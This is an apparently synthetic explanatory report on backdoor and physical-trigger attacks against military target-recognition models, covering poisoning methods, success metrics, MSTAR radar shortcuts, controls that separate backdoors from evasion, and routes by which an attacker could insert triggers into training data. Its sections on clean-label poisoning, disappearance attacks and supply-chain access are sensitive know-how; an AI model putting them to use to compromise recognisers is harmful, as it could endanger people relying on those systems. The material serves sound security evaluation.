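# Physically realizable backdoor triggers against military target recognition

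## How target recognisers are trained, poisoned and triggered

A target recogniser is a trained model that finds or identifies military objects, or their radars and radios, in sensor data. Engineers call this task automatic target recognition. Armed forces want it because cameras and radars now collect far more data than analysts can review, and because an autonomous vehicle or aircraft needs to tell a tank from a lorry.

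A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in such a model during training. When a particular pattern, the trigger, is present, the model returns an answer that the attacker chose beforehand, called the target label ("target" here means the attacker's aim, not the vehicle). Otherwise the model works normally. Some triggers are only changed numbers in a stored file. A physical trigger exists in the scene or on the air, as paint, a warm panel, a metal reflector or a transmitted waveform, and has to reach the model through the sensor.

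### What goes into the model and what comes out

A camera gives the model a grid of colour values. A thermal camera gives it a grid of infrared intensities, which depend on how hot each surface is and how well it radiates. A radio receiver gives it repeated samples of a signal's strength and phase, from which the model identifies the type of modulation, the kind of radar or, in some systems, the individual transmitter.

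Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes from along the flight path into an image. Each pixel holds the strength of the echo and its phase, a measure of fine timing. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* that a user can drop the phase and keep a grey picture. The picture is noisy and geometrically distorted, and they say that learning to tell vehicles apart in it takes months of training and years of practice. SAR images have no colour or texture in the ordinary sense. A vehicle's appearance changes with its shape and material, the ground around it and the aspect angle, which is the direction from which the sensor views it. A person skimming a poisoned set of images is therefore probably less likely to notice something odd if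 they are radar images than if they are photographs.

Choosing a sensor involves trade-offs. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes cameras as cheap, small and passive, but dependent on light. Thermal cameras are also passive but work at night. SAR works day and night from much farther away, but it is bulkier, needs more power and transmits a signal that gives away the sensor's position.

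Whatever the sensor, a recogniser is usually either a classifier or a detector. A classifier receives one object, or one stretch of signal, and returns a probability for each class it was trained to recognise. The class with the highest probability is taken as the answer. A detector receives a whole scene and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Testers count a box as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true object enough, often by half.

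A classifier therefore needs an earlier step to find the object. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, describe the usual arrangement at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. A full radar scene may cover a square kilometre or more. A pre-screener cuts out small "chips" of a few hundred square metres that might contain a vehicle, and a separate model then classifies each chip. On 100 background scenes, a typical pre-screener produced 1,160 such chips from buildings, trees, fences and similar objects. A trigger aimed at the classifier can work only if the pre-screener passes on the chip that contains it.

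### One backdoor from start to finish

The backdoor attack in its present form dates from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used handwritten digits and then American road signs. The road-sign experiment is the easiest to follow.

Training starts from examples $x_i$ with correct labels $z_i$. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters $\Theta$, so as to make the total error over all the examples as small as it can:

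$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

Here $F_\Theta(x_i)$ is the model's output and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the label. The sum includes clean and poisoned examples in the same way, so if some examples consistently pair a pattern with a label, the model also lowers its total error by learning that pairing.

Gu and colleagues started with 8,612 images of road signs, classed as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They copied some of the images, digitally pasted a small yellow square onto the sign in each copy, scaled to the sign's size, and changed the label of the marked stop signs to "speed limit". They then trained a standard detector on the original and altered images together.

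The detector learned both rules. Gu and colleagues compare the result to two networks, one that classifies signs and one that detects the square, with a final step that lets the second override the first. The attacker cannot add a second network, because the customer specifies the design, but training can find parameters that make a single network behave in the same way. In a network trained with the yellow square, they found groups of neurons in a late layer that responded only when the square was present. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally that large networks can memorise odd examples with little loss on normal ones.

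An honestly trained detector averaged 90.0% accuracy on unmarked images, and the backdoored one averaged 89.3%. A customer whose acceptance test checks only average accuracy on clean images would accept either, because none of those images contain the yellow-square trigger. The average hides a larger drop on speed-limit signs, the class the attacker had chosen as the target label. Accuracy there fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a version that used a picture of a bomb as the trigger. A customer who compared the detector class by class with an honest model might have become suspicious, but customers rarely have one.

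The backdoored detector reported 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the yellow square was pasted on them, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. To test whether the attack would work in the real world, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

That photograph is deservedly famous, but it is a single picture of one sign. The 95% is the model's confidence in that one answer, not the attack's success rate. The experiment shows that a backdoor planted entirely by digital means can be triggered by a real piece of paper in front of a camera, but not how often this works, at what distances or in what light.

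In the same work, the yellow square also hurt the clean detector, whose average accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0% on marked images, so part of any sticker's effect comes from the sticker itself rather than from the backdoor. The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored American network to Swedish road signs using clean data, it scored 74.9% on unmarked signs and 61.6% on marked ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network adapted from a clean original. The surviving effect was a loss of accuracy on marked signs, which is much less specific than making the network read a stop sign as a speed limit.

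*BadNets* assumes an attacker who trains the model and can change anything about the training. Later work often assumes much less control. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) suppose that the attacker only publishes a poisoned dataset and has no part in the training. According to Zhao and colleagues, most backdoor attacks alter both the image and its label, but "clean-label" attacks alter only the image, so an inspector who checks labels finds nothing wrong. Unlike all of these, an evasion attack fools an untampered model by changing only its input during use.

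### Misnamed, missed or invented

A classifier can fail only by assigning the wrong label, but if one of its labels is "no target", that error can remove a vehicle from the operator's screen. A detector can fail in three ways, and Chan and colleagues planted backdoors that caused all three.

A backdoored detector may locate a vehicle correctly but mislabel it, reporting a tank as a truck. To plant this error, the attacker changes the object's class in the training label and leaves its position alone. The detector may also miss the vehicle altogether. In this case the attacker deletes the marked object from the training label, so that the model learns to treat it as background. Or the detector may report an object where none exists, after training on marked patches of empty scene labelled as objects. *ODPure* (2026) calls this last result a "ghost" detection.

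In a military setting, a missed launcher is a threat nobody acts on, while a ghost launcher draws attention, and perhaps a weapon, to an empty field. A mark that hides a vehicle or changes its label normally has to travel with the vehicle and stay in the sensor's view, but a mark on the ground can create a ghost with no vehicle present. Chan and colleagues also built a version in which one mark in the corner of the image changed the label of every object in it. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a more recent attack, Detector Collapse, in which a single backdoor can cause all three errors across a whole scene.

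*BadDet+* (2026) counts only a handful of published backdoor attacks on detectors, compared with a large literature on classifiers. Many military uses involve searching terrain, which requires a detector, so assessments of those uses often have to rely on results from classifiers.

### Three numbers and how to read them

Papers on backdoors commonly report three measures. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 5,000 images of ten vehicle types, and an attacker has altered 100 of them so that a certain mark makes the classifier answer "truck". The developer, or a researcher playing both roles, then tests the classifier.

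| Measure | What the tester counts | Invented example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | Altered or supplied training images, out of all training images | 100 of 5,000 | 2% |
| Clean accuracy | Correct answers, out of all test images without the mark | 960 of 1,000 | 96% |
| Attack success rate | Marked vehicles called "truck", out of all marked vehicles that are not trucks | 270 of 300 | 90% |

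The condition in the last row, that the vehicles are not trucks to begin with, is easy to overlook. If the tester adds 100 marked images of real trucks and the model labels 98 of them correctly, the measured success rate rises only from 90% to 92%. But if a weak attack makes the model label only 30 of the 300 other vehicles as trucks, adding the same images raises the rate from a true 10% to 32%.

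Poisoning rates can be misread because they depend on whether the total includes the added images. Gu and colleagues add marked copies to the full training set, so 500 copies added to 5,000 images make up 10% of the original set but 9.1% of the enlarged one. Their attack worked in digit experiments with 10% poisoned images, but this does not show whether a real attacker could supply that share.

The measures are harder to compare for detectors. Researchers usually score a detector by average precision, which combines how many objects it finds with how many false reports it makes as the confidence threshold changes. Chan and colleagues point out that this score is meaningless for a disappearance attack if the tester uses the attacker's labels, which contain no objects of the vanished class. They score the output against the original labels instead, so a low score means the attack succeeded.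 The headline percentages in two detector papers may therefore not be comparable, because a high figure may favour the attacker in only one of them.

### MSTAR, the dataset behind most radar results

Researchers working on military vehicles in radar images have mostly relied on one dataset, the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) set, whereas those working with photographs can choose among many large public datasets. MSTAR came out of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory. *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic target recognition* (Diemunsch and Wissinger, 1998) describes the programme's own recogniser, which predicted a vehicle's radar signature from a stored model and compared it with the image. Later researchers have mainly used the programme's data.

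Sandia National Laboratories supplied the radar. Wise and colleagues report that the aircraft collected images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996, at a resolution of one foot. The public release holds 17,096 target chips of 11 types. Ten are real vehicles, including the T-72 and T-62 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, several wheeled armoured vehicles, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. The eleventh is SLICY, a test object made of simple geometric shapes. *NUDT4MSTAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the total as 14,557, which is the total without the 2,539 SLICY images.

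The radar viewed the vehicles from all around and from several heights. By convention, researchers train on images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and test on images taken at 15. With one vehicle of each type, the counts that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list total 2,747 training images and 2,425 test images. The set is small by current standards, and the same ten vehicles appear in training and testing, seen from downward angles only two degrees apart.

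Models do very well on MSTAR. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* reports near-perfect accuracy for standard networks when the training and test heights are close. Some of that accuracy has little to do with the vehicles. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf note that methods can score well on MSTAR even when the target is missing from the image, because the background is enough to identify it, and *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* raises the same problem. The collection records suggest one possible reason. The BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 images come from Alabama and most of the other types from Florida, so models may be able to use the ground to identify the vehicle.

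Researchers keep using MSTAR in spite of this, mostly because nothing else is as convenient. Radar images of this kind are more expensive to collect than photographs because they require an aircraft, a radar and a field of military vehicles whose identities have been recorded. The SAMPLE paper gives that cost as the likely reason nobody replaced the set for over 20 years. MSTAR is also free, and the Air Force laboratory still lists it on the Sensor Data Management System's *Available Data* page. Researchers can compare new methods with three decades of published scores, though Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found more than 17 versions of the standard test in circulation. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, have now released a set of 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types in five kinds of scene to replace MSTAR. In early 2025 they still described MSTAR as the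 most used set.

A model that already identifies vehicles from the grass around them may also learn a planted bright spot more readily than one that has had to learn the vehicles themselves, so success rates on MSTAR could overstate how well backdoor attacks work. The MSTAR images were recorded in Alabama in 1995, so researchers can't attach a reflector to the tank and can only test triggers added to the images afterwards by computer.

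## Deciding whether a claimed effect is a backdoor

When a recogniser misidentifies a vehicle that carries an unusual patch or reflector, a backdoor is only one possible explanation. The mark may be an evasion attack, a pattern that fools a model nobody has tampered with. It may match an accidental shortcut, a feature that happened to accompany one class in the training images, such as the ground at one collection site. Or it may simply hide part of the vehicle, as a net or board would, making the vehicle harder for any model or person to recognise.

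Each explanation calls for a different response. If the cause is a backdoor, the owner should stop trusting whoever supplied the data or the model, and can expect a model trained on other data not to respond to that trigger. Retraining on new data will not reliably stop an evasion attack, because the weakness comes from ordinary training and an opponent who can study a similar model may find it again. If the model learned a shortcut, it needs more varied training images. If the target was concealed, the owner needs another sensor or a second look from a different angle.

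Seeing a model fail is usually not enough to show that it has a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its testers trained more than 19,000 models, about half of them with planted backdoors, and research teams tried to identify those. Backdoors and evasion attacks looked very similar because in both cases a patch on the image made the model fail, but only a backdoor involves tampering with the training. Badly trained models also caused false alarms, since they can keep misreading one class with no trigger present.

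### Clean and poisoned models, with and without the signature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give a formal definition. Let $S$ be the original training set. The attacker leaves most of it, $S_C$, alone and replaces the rest with poisoned examples $P$. Let $\tau$ be the change that adds the trigger and swaps the true label for the attacker's, let $S'$ be a set of test inputs, and let $\text{Perf}(A \to B)$ be the performance on $B$ of a model trained on $A$. A backdoor attack succeeds if

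$$\text{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to \tau(S')) \text{ is large} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to S') \approx \text{Perf}(S \to S').$$

The two conditions require that the trigger works and that the model otherwise performs normally. They cover three of the four combinations of clean or poisoned model and clean or triggered input, leaving out the clean model on triggered inputs, $\text{Perf}(S \to \tau(S'))$. If that is also large, the trigger works without any poisoning. Khaddaj and colleagues add this comparison later, when they measure a trigger by how much the model's output changes between training on none of the poisoned examples and training on all of them.

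The deciding test compares a poisoned model with a clean one, showing each the same objects with and without the suspected signature. The tester counts how often each model makes the error the attacker is thought to want in each of the four combinations. The two models must have the same design and be trained in the same way on the same data, apart from the attacker's changes. Several of each would be better, because two clean training runs never produce quite the same model. The table gives the usual interpretations of the results.

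| Clean model, no signature | Clean model, signature | Poisoned model, no signature | Poisoned model, signature | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Rare | Rare | Frequent | Backdoor |
| Rare | Frequent | Rare | Equally frequent | Evasion, a shortcut or concealment |
| Rare | Occasional | Rare | Frequent | Backdoor, helped by the object itself |
| Rare | Rare | Frequent | Equally frequent | Poisoning damaged the model but planted no trigger |
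| Rare | Rare | Rare | Rare | The signature has no effect, at least in this form |

Real results are rarely so tidy, so it helps to put a number on the comparison. Write $c_0$ and $c_1$ for the clean model's error rates without and with the signature, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the poisoned model's. The part of the effect that comes from the poisoning is then

$$(p_1 - p_0) - (c_1 - c_0).$$

Suppose that a clean model classifies 2% of unmarked tanks and 12% of marked tanks as trucks, while the poisoned model does so for 3% and 90%. The mark raises this rate by 10 percentage points in the clean model and 87 in the poisoned one, so 77 points are attributable to the backdoor. The subtraction is less useful when the clean model already fails on nearly every marked object, because a backdoor can then cause few additional failures.

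A backdoor may still be present when a test finds no effect, because its trigger may work only under certain conditions. Reese and colleagues planted some triggers that worked on only one class of object, some that worked only in one part of the image, and some that worked only in a particular colour. A tester who puts the right mark on the wrong vehicle would find nothing. If nobody knows what the signature looks like, the tester cannot fill in half of the table. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that only the trainer's secret key can set off, in a model that otherwise looks exactly like an honestly trained one.

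### Blank boards and black squares

If the signature also works on the clean model, the tester still has to find out why. The simplest control is a blank object of the same size. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) compared such a control with their own attack, a hand-held board of warm light bulbs arranged to make a thermal detector miss the person behind it. They had not poisoned the detector, so this was an evasion attack.

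Zhu and colleagues filmed volunteers walking the same route three times, once with the bulb board, once with a blank board of the same size and once with nothing. They recorded 20 short videos, half of them indoors, at distances of 3 to 15 metres and up to 45 degrees to either side. The detector's average precision fell by 34.48% with the bulb board and by 14.91% with the blank one. The blank board therefore caused over two fifths of the fall, presumably because it covered part of the body and looked unlike anything in the training images. The bulb pattern added the remaining 19.57 percentage points.

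If someone poisoned a detector with the bulb board as its trigger and reported only that average precision fell by 34.48% when the board appeared, readers would attribute the whole drop to the backdoor, even though a clean detector shows the same drop. The report would need results for a clean model, to show how much of the drop depends on poisoning, and for a blank board, to show how much depends on the pattern.

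The gap between the attack and its blank control was wider on stored images, where a simulated bulb patch lowered average precision by 64.12%, a blank patch by 29.69% and a patch of random noise by 25.05%. Both the attack and the blank control lost roughly half their effect when Zhu and colleagues moved to real boards, but the comparison is rough because they also changed the people and the camera.

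Evasion attacks often carry over to other models. Zhu and colleagues designed a second board against three detectors at once, then tried it in front of two others that had played no part in the design. Average precision fell by 21.67% and 25.17%. A model that never saw the poisoned examples has no reason to respond to a trigger in particular, so an effect that appears across independently trained models counts against a backdoor. (Without a blank-board figure for these two detectors, some of their loss may again be concealment.)

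Reese and colleagues ran a fuller version of this comparison on road-sign classifiers. They optimised patches against clean and poisoned models, then replaced the pattern with plain black, random noise or an unfamiliar road sign. Black or noisy patches in the background had no effect at any size. On the sign itself, a black patch did some harm, usually more than noise or the unfamiliar sign, but the optimised patches always did the most. Small patches on the sign sometimes succeeded more than 80% of the time on poisoned models. Where the class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger, so the search for an evasion pattern had in effect found the backdoor.

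Once Reese and colleagues set those cases aside, the patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models. A patch that fools one model of unknown history could therefore be an evasion attack or a rediscovered trigger, and only testing it on a clean model can distinguish the two. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) reports such a difference. Each of eight poisoned TrojAI classifiers failed completely under at least one of four triggers constructed for it, while two clean classifiers still classified more than half of the patched images correctly.

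### Shortcuts, accidental and planted

A shortcut is harder to tell from a backdoor, because in both cases the model has learned during training to associate a feature with a label. Reese and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier of overhead images that learns to associate football pitches with schools, and so labels a military base with a pitch as a school. An opponent who noticed this could build a pitch at a base on purpose, and the pitch would act as a trigger even though nobody had poisoned the training data.

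Khaddaj and colleagues found something similar in ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, where adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model answer "tennis ball". They also built a real backdoor by pasting hats onto pictures of cats and leaving the labels unchanged. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in unpoisoned models. *EX-RAY* (2021) calls such features natural triggers and notes that they are often strong features of the target class, such as a bird's eyes and beak.

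If the tester makes the clean model for the two-by-two test by removing a suspicious group of training images, and the effect disappears, then those images caused it. But the effect would also disappear if the images contained an innocent coincidence, so comparing models can't show whether someone planted them. That requires evidence of where the images came from and who handled them.

In radar images, accidental shortcuts are strong enough to affect almost any claim. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, erased the centre of every MSTAR image, including the vehicle, and trained a modern network on what was left. The network still identified the vehicle type correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, trace these shortcuts to background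 textures and vehicle-to-background brightness ratios that are much the same in the training and test sets.

Shaya repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, Liu and colleagues' replacement for MSTAR. With the vehicle erased, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. When Shaya trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones, the background lowered accuracy, which was 22.8% on whole images and 30.8% when the network saw only the vehicle. Researchers who record marked vehicles in one place and unmarked ones in another could therefore mistake the effect of the different background for the effect of the mark. Shaya recommends reporting results for the background alone and the vehicle alone alongside any accuracy figure.

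Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, deliberately added shortcuts to MSTAR. Their model is a tensor network, a method from quantum physics that runs on ordinary computers and stores a very large table of weights as many small linked tables. Trained on the original images of eight classes, it reached 99.05% accuracy.

Scharf and colleagues then set a single background pixel in every image to a brightness that depended on the vehicle's class, with a little noise so that it blended in. The retrained model scored 99.3% on test images altered in the same way, but 92.68% on the original ones. In another experiment, they gave each class its own faint noise pattern across the whole background. Accuracy was 99.86% on altered images and 82.18% on the original ones.

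A customer who held back some of the supplied images for testing would have seen only the higher figures, both slightly better than the honest model's. Scharf and colleagues point out that the drop cannot be measured without clean data, but they found that they could also spot the problem by examining the model.

For each pixel, they divided the network into that pixel and everything else, including the output. A standard decomposition then expresses the connection between the two parts as a set of coefficients $\alpha_i$, whose squares add up to one when the network is normalised. The entropy of the connection is

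$$H = -\sum_i \alpha_i^2 \log \alpha_i^2.$$

If one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0, the entropy is zero and the pixel shares no information with the rest of the model. If the usual encoding represents each pixel by two numbers, there are at most two coefficients, and the entropy reaches its maximum of $\log 2$ when they are equal. The calculation uses only the trained weights, not images.

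In the clean model, the high-entropy pixels were in the middle of the image, where the vehicle is. In the model with the planted pixel, that pixel had by far the highest entropy. In the model with the noise patterns, the background stood out instead.

This is a good demonstration, but it has limits. The exact calculation depends on a tensor network without loops, and most recognisers are other kinds of neural network. The images were only 32 pixels across. Scharf and colleagues also split MSTAR at random, which can put near-identical views of one vehicle in both the training and test sets and make high scores easier to get. Shaya avoids random splits for this reason. A high entropy shows what the model relies on, but not whether someone put it there or it arose by accident.

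The experiment also did not plant a backdoor in the full sense. Scharf and colleagues altered every training image, whereas a backdoor attacker usually alters a small share. Accuracy on clean images fell by 6 and 17 points, a loss that a careful attacker would avoid. They did not report how the model classified a tank carrying the pixel value assigned to trucks, which is the test of whether an attacker could choose the model's answer.

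### How physical was the test?

The controls show what caused an effect, but not whether it would survive outside a computer, which depends on how the signature reached the model. It helps to distinguish four levels of evidence.

| Evidence level | How the signature reaches the model | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Digital insertion | Someone edits a stored image or signal | The sensor, the scene and all the processing that came before the file |
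| Simulated sensing | A computer model of the object, scene or sensor generates it | Whatever the computer model omits or gets wrong |
| Staged physical test | A real sensor records a real object or transmission in conditions the researchers chose | Longer ranges, bad weather and unplanned angles, and often the operational sensor and software |
| Field trial | The intended sensor and processing chain record it in conditions like those of actual use | Places, seasons and opponents that the trial did not include |

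Training and testing can use triggers at different levels. *BadNets* used digital marks in training and a real Post-it note in testing. For a claim about use, the level of the test is the one that matters.

The word "physical" in a title may refer to any of these levels except, usually, the last. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024), published in China's *Journal of Radars*, covers evasion attacks rather than backdoors and finds that most methods change the finished two-dimensional image. A smaller group uses some radar physics. These methods represent a vehicle as a few strong reflecting points, each with a position and a response taken from a scattering formula, and then add points or disturb the existing ones.

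The result looks more like something a metal object might cause. But Ruan and colleagues call these attacks pseudo-physical because the formula changes the image without going through the radar's actual imaging process, and because the method has no way of acting on a three-dimensional object. They define a physical attack as one that changes how the object itself scatters the radar signal or that transmits a carefully controlled interfering signal. On the scale above, the pseudo-physical methods are at best simulated sensing. Researchers have a reason to stop there, since a real test needs a radar on an aircraft and a vehicle on the ground.

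Camera studies more often include a real object. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) uses everyday objects that people wear or hold, which appear in both the training and test photographs without image editing. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports digital, virtual and real tests, so a reader has to check which kind produced a given figure. *Detector Collapse* (2024) tested real triggers 1 to 5 metres from the camera, with 100 consecutive frames for each combination of distance and angle. These were staged physical tests, at much closer range than most military sensors operate.

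In that test, triggers with a fixed pattern became unreliable as the distance and angle changed, and the researchers turned to natural objects such as a basketball. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) gives the general reason, which is that most attacks use a trigger with the same appearance and position in every training image. The backdoor weakens when the trigger looks different or appears somewhere else, as it will in front of a real camera. A success rate from digital insertion is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of how well the same trigger would work as a physical object, unless its designers trained the model on that kind of variation.

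A high evidence level does not make up for missing controls. If a photograph shows a real patch fooling a real detector, but the test included no clean model or blank patch, the cause could still be evasion or concealment. A digital test of clean and poisoned models, each with the trigger and with a blank patch, can show that the poisoning caused the effect, but not whether the sensor would pick up the trigger's signature.

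## Checking whether the trigger could enter the training data

A backdoor exists only if someone arranged for the trigger and the attacker's chosen output to appear together during training. To assess a claimed trigger, an evaluator can ask who could have done this, how many examples they could have supplied, and whether those examples resembled what the sensor would later record. A claim can fail on any of these points before anyone tests a model.

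### What the attacker adds to the training objective

The training formula given earlier added up the errors on all the examples. Splitting that sum in two separates the attacker's part from the rest. Suppose a training set has $n$ clean examples $x_i$ with correct labels $z_i$, and $m$ triggered examples $\tilde{x}_j$ that all carry the target label $t$. Training then looks for the parameters

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(\tilde{x}_j), t\big) \right].$$

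The first sum measures error on clean data and keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs. The second measures error on triggered data against the attacker's label. If the target label is "truck", a marked tank adds to this sum whenever the model is confident that it is a tank. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second sum counts.

Wenger and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, use this objective with $\lambda = 1$ because their attacker supplies images but does not control training, and so can make the second sum larger only by supplying more examples. An attacker who controls training can instead raise $\lambda$. Setting it to 5 has the same effect on the objective as including every poisoned image five times.

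The model can make both sums small only if it can tell triggered examples from clean ones. Suppose an attacker fixes a warm panel to the tanks in 5% of the tank images and labels those images "truck", but the panel is too faint for the thermal camera to register. Marked and unmarked tanks then look the same. Unless the model memorises individual images, which doesn't help with new ones, the best it can do is give every tank a 95% probability of being a tank and 5% of being a truck, so it still answers "tank". A physical trigger therefore has to show up in the training data at the resolution the model receives, after any cropping and shrinking.

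### Control of labels, examples or training

Someone who controls only the labels can still plant a backdoor. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that falsifies labels without changing any images, so the trigger has to be a feature that some of the images already have. In one of the attack's weaker settings, most images generated to set off the backdoor failed, but images that naturally had the feature still set it off with high probability. A dishonest labeller could not use this method to make a trigger of an object that appears in none of the recordings.

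Someone who controls training examples can add a new object to the data. Zhao and colleagues list open datasets, web scraping and third-party vendors as the usual routes, along with federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. A recogniser that starts from public images or a downloaded network can be tampered with in more ways than one trained only on an armed force's own collection flights, where the risk comes mainly from the people who collect, label and store the data.

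The attacker does not need access to every class in the training data. Wenger and colleagues simulated an attacker who controlled 10 of the 75 people in a face-recognition dataset and poisoned a quarter of those people's photographs. The target label was always one of the 65 people the attacker did not control. Of the six worn objects tested as triggers, four succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, while coloured dots succeeded 85% of the time and white tape 68%.

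Detectors appear to be harder to poison through data alone. *BadDet+* compares attacks that only alter training data with one that also changes the training objective. In the data-only attack meant to change an object's class, three detectors reported the attacker's class for over 99% of marked objects, but they also reported the true class for 45% to 76% of them, in a second box on the same object. An operator who sees both "tank" and "truck" on one vehicle may well look again. Data-only attacks meant to make objects disappear succeeded on 29% to 62% of marked objects with two of the detectors, though some versions reached about 97% with the third. Much higher poisoning rates did not remove the failures.

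*BadDet+* keeps the detector's ordinary training loss and adds a weighted penalty that rises steeply when the detector is confident of a marked object's true class. This cut the share of marked objects still reported under their true class to about 3% or less. In the other version of the attack, which makes marked objects disappear, 97% or more of them went undetected. The attack also lowered one detector's average precision on clean images by about six points, which a careful customer might notice. The attacker has to control the training run, which is plausible if the owner rents a cloud training service or builds on someone else's network, but much less so if the owner trains from scratch on its own machines. Evidence about who ran the training therefore matters more for a claimed backdoor in a detector than for one in a classifier.

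### Altered labels and correct labels

In altered-label poisoning, the attacker puts a mark on a tank and labels the picture as a truck. The mark is the only feature that consistently predicts the wrong label, so the model learns it quickly. However, anyone who compares the picture with the label can see the error. The marked pictures are even easier to find and remove if they also share a visible object.

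Correct-label poisoning avoids that check. In the simplest version, the attacker marks real trucks and leaves the label "truck" unchanged. This usually fails because the model can already recognize the trucks by their appearance. The error on those examples is small with or without the mark, so training does little to make the model depend on it.

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tested this on face recognition with real sunglasses as the trigger. They added correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing sunglasses to the training data, then checked whether another person in sunglasses received the target's name. For four of the five pairs of people, the attack never worked, whether they poisoned 5% or 10% of the target person's photographs. In the fifth pair, it succeeded 35.0% of the time with 5% poisoned and 81.5%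 with 10%, but 26.2% of attempts succeeded with no poisoned photographs. The researchers think the target person's own eyeglasses resembled the trigger, which would make this pair partly a case of the accidental shortcut described earlier.

A more elaborate method did much better. The attacker takes ordinary, correctly labelled pictures of the target class and changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. An optimiser picks the changes so that training on these pictures pushes the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on mislabelled, triggered pictures would. The trigger never appears in the training set. The attack succeeded 85% to 100% of the time on faces with real sunglasses at test time. It succeeded only 5% to 36% of the time when a tennis ball next to a cat was meant to make an animal classifier report another species. Dao and colleagues suggest that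 sunglasses work better because they hide the eyes and nose, which a face recogniser relies on, whereas a tennis ball is too minor a feature to outweigh the cat.

This method requires more of the attacker than altering labels does. In the experiments, the attacker had access to the training set, knew the model's design, and had photographs of the source person wearing the trigger. The backdoors could also be imprecise. With a fake beard as the trigger, similar-looking objects set off one backdoor 50.8% of the time, though the rate for sunglasses was only 0.7%. A military owner might therefore see unexplained errors before an opponent used the trigger.

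### Recording the marked object or adding it by computer

To make the model learn a real object, an attacker can record it on the right vehicles with the right kind of sensor. The poisoned examples then contain the shadows, blur and changes of appearance that the sensor will also record in use. Collecting these examples takes a lot of work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, call physical attacks labour-intensive and time-consuming, and Dao and colleagues had to collect 21,238 face images to study theirs.

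*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a way to avoid some of this effort. Large public photo collections already contain many pictures of objects appearing together, so an attacker could choose an object that often appears beside others as the trigger. Comparable collections of radar images of military vehicles probably don't exist, because the public datasets are small and show few objects besides the vehicle.

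The easier option is to add a picture of the trigger to existing images by computer and later carry the real object into view. *DiffPhysBA* (2024), a study of systems that re-identify people across surveillance cameras, treats this as the more realistic option for an attacker. It also gives the main objection, that a generated trigger looks different from the real object, which lowers the success rate.

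The mismatch matters because the model learns whatever feature best predicts the target label in the poisoned examples, and the real object may lack that feature. A pasted square has sharp edges, the same colour in every image and no shadow. If the model learned to respond to the sharp edges, a real board with blurred edges may not set off the backdoor. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which tested digitally trained models on printed stickers photographed with phones, lists errors caused by printing alone, including uneven colour, ragged or blurred edges and small differences in size. Distance, weather and the sensor add further errors. *BadDet+* cites earlier work in which detectors trained on synthetic triggers responded poorly to physical ones on traffic signs.

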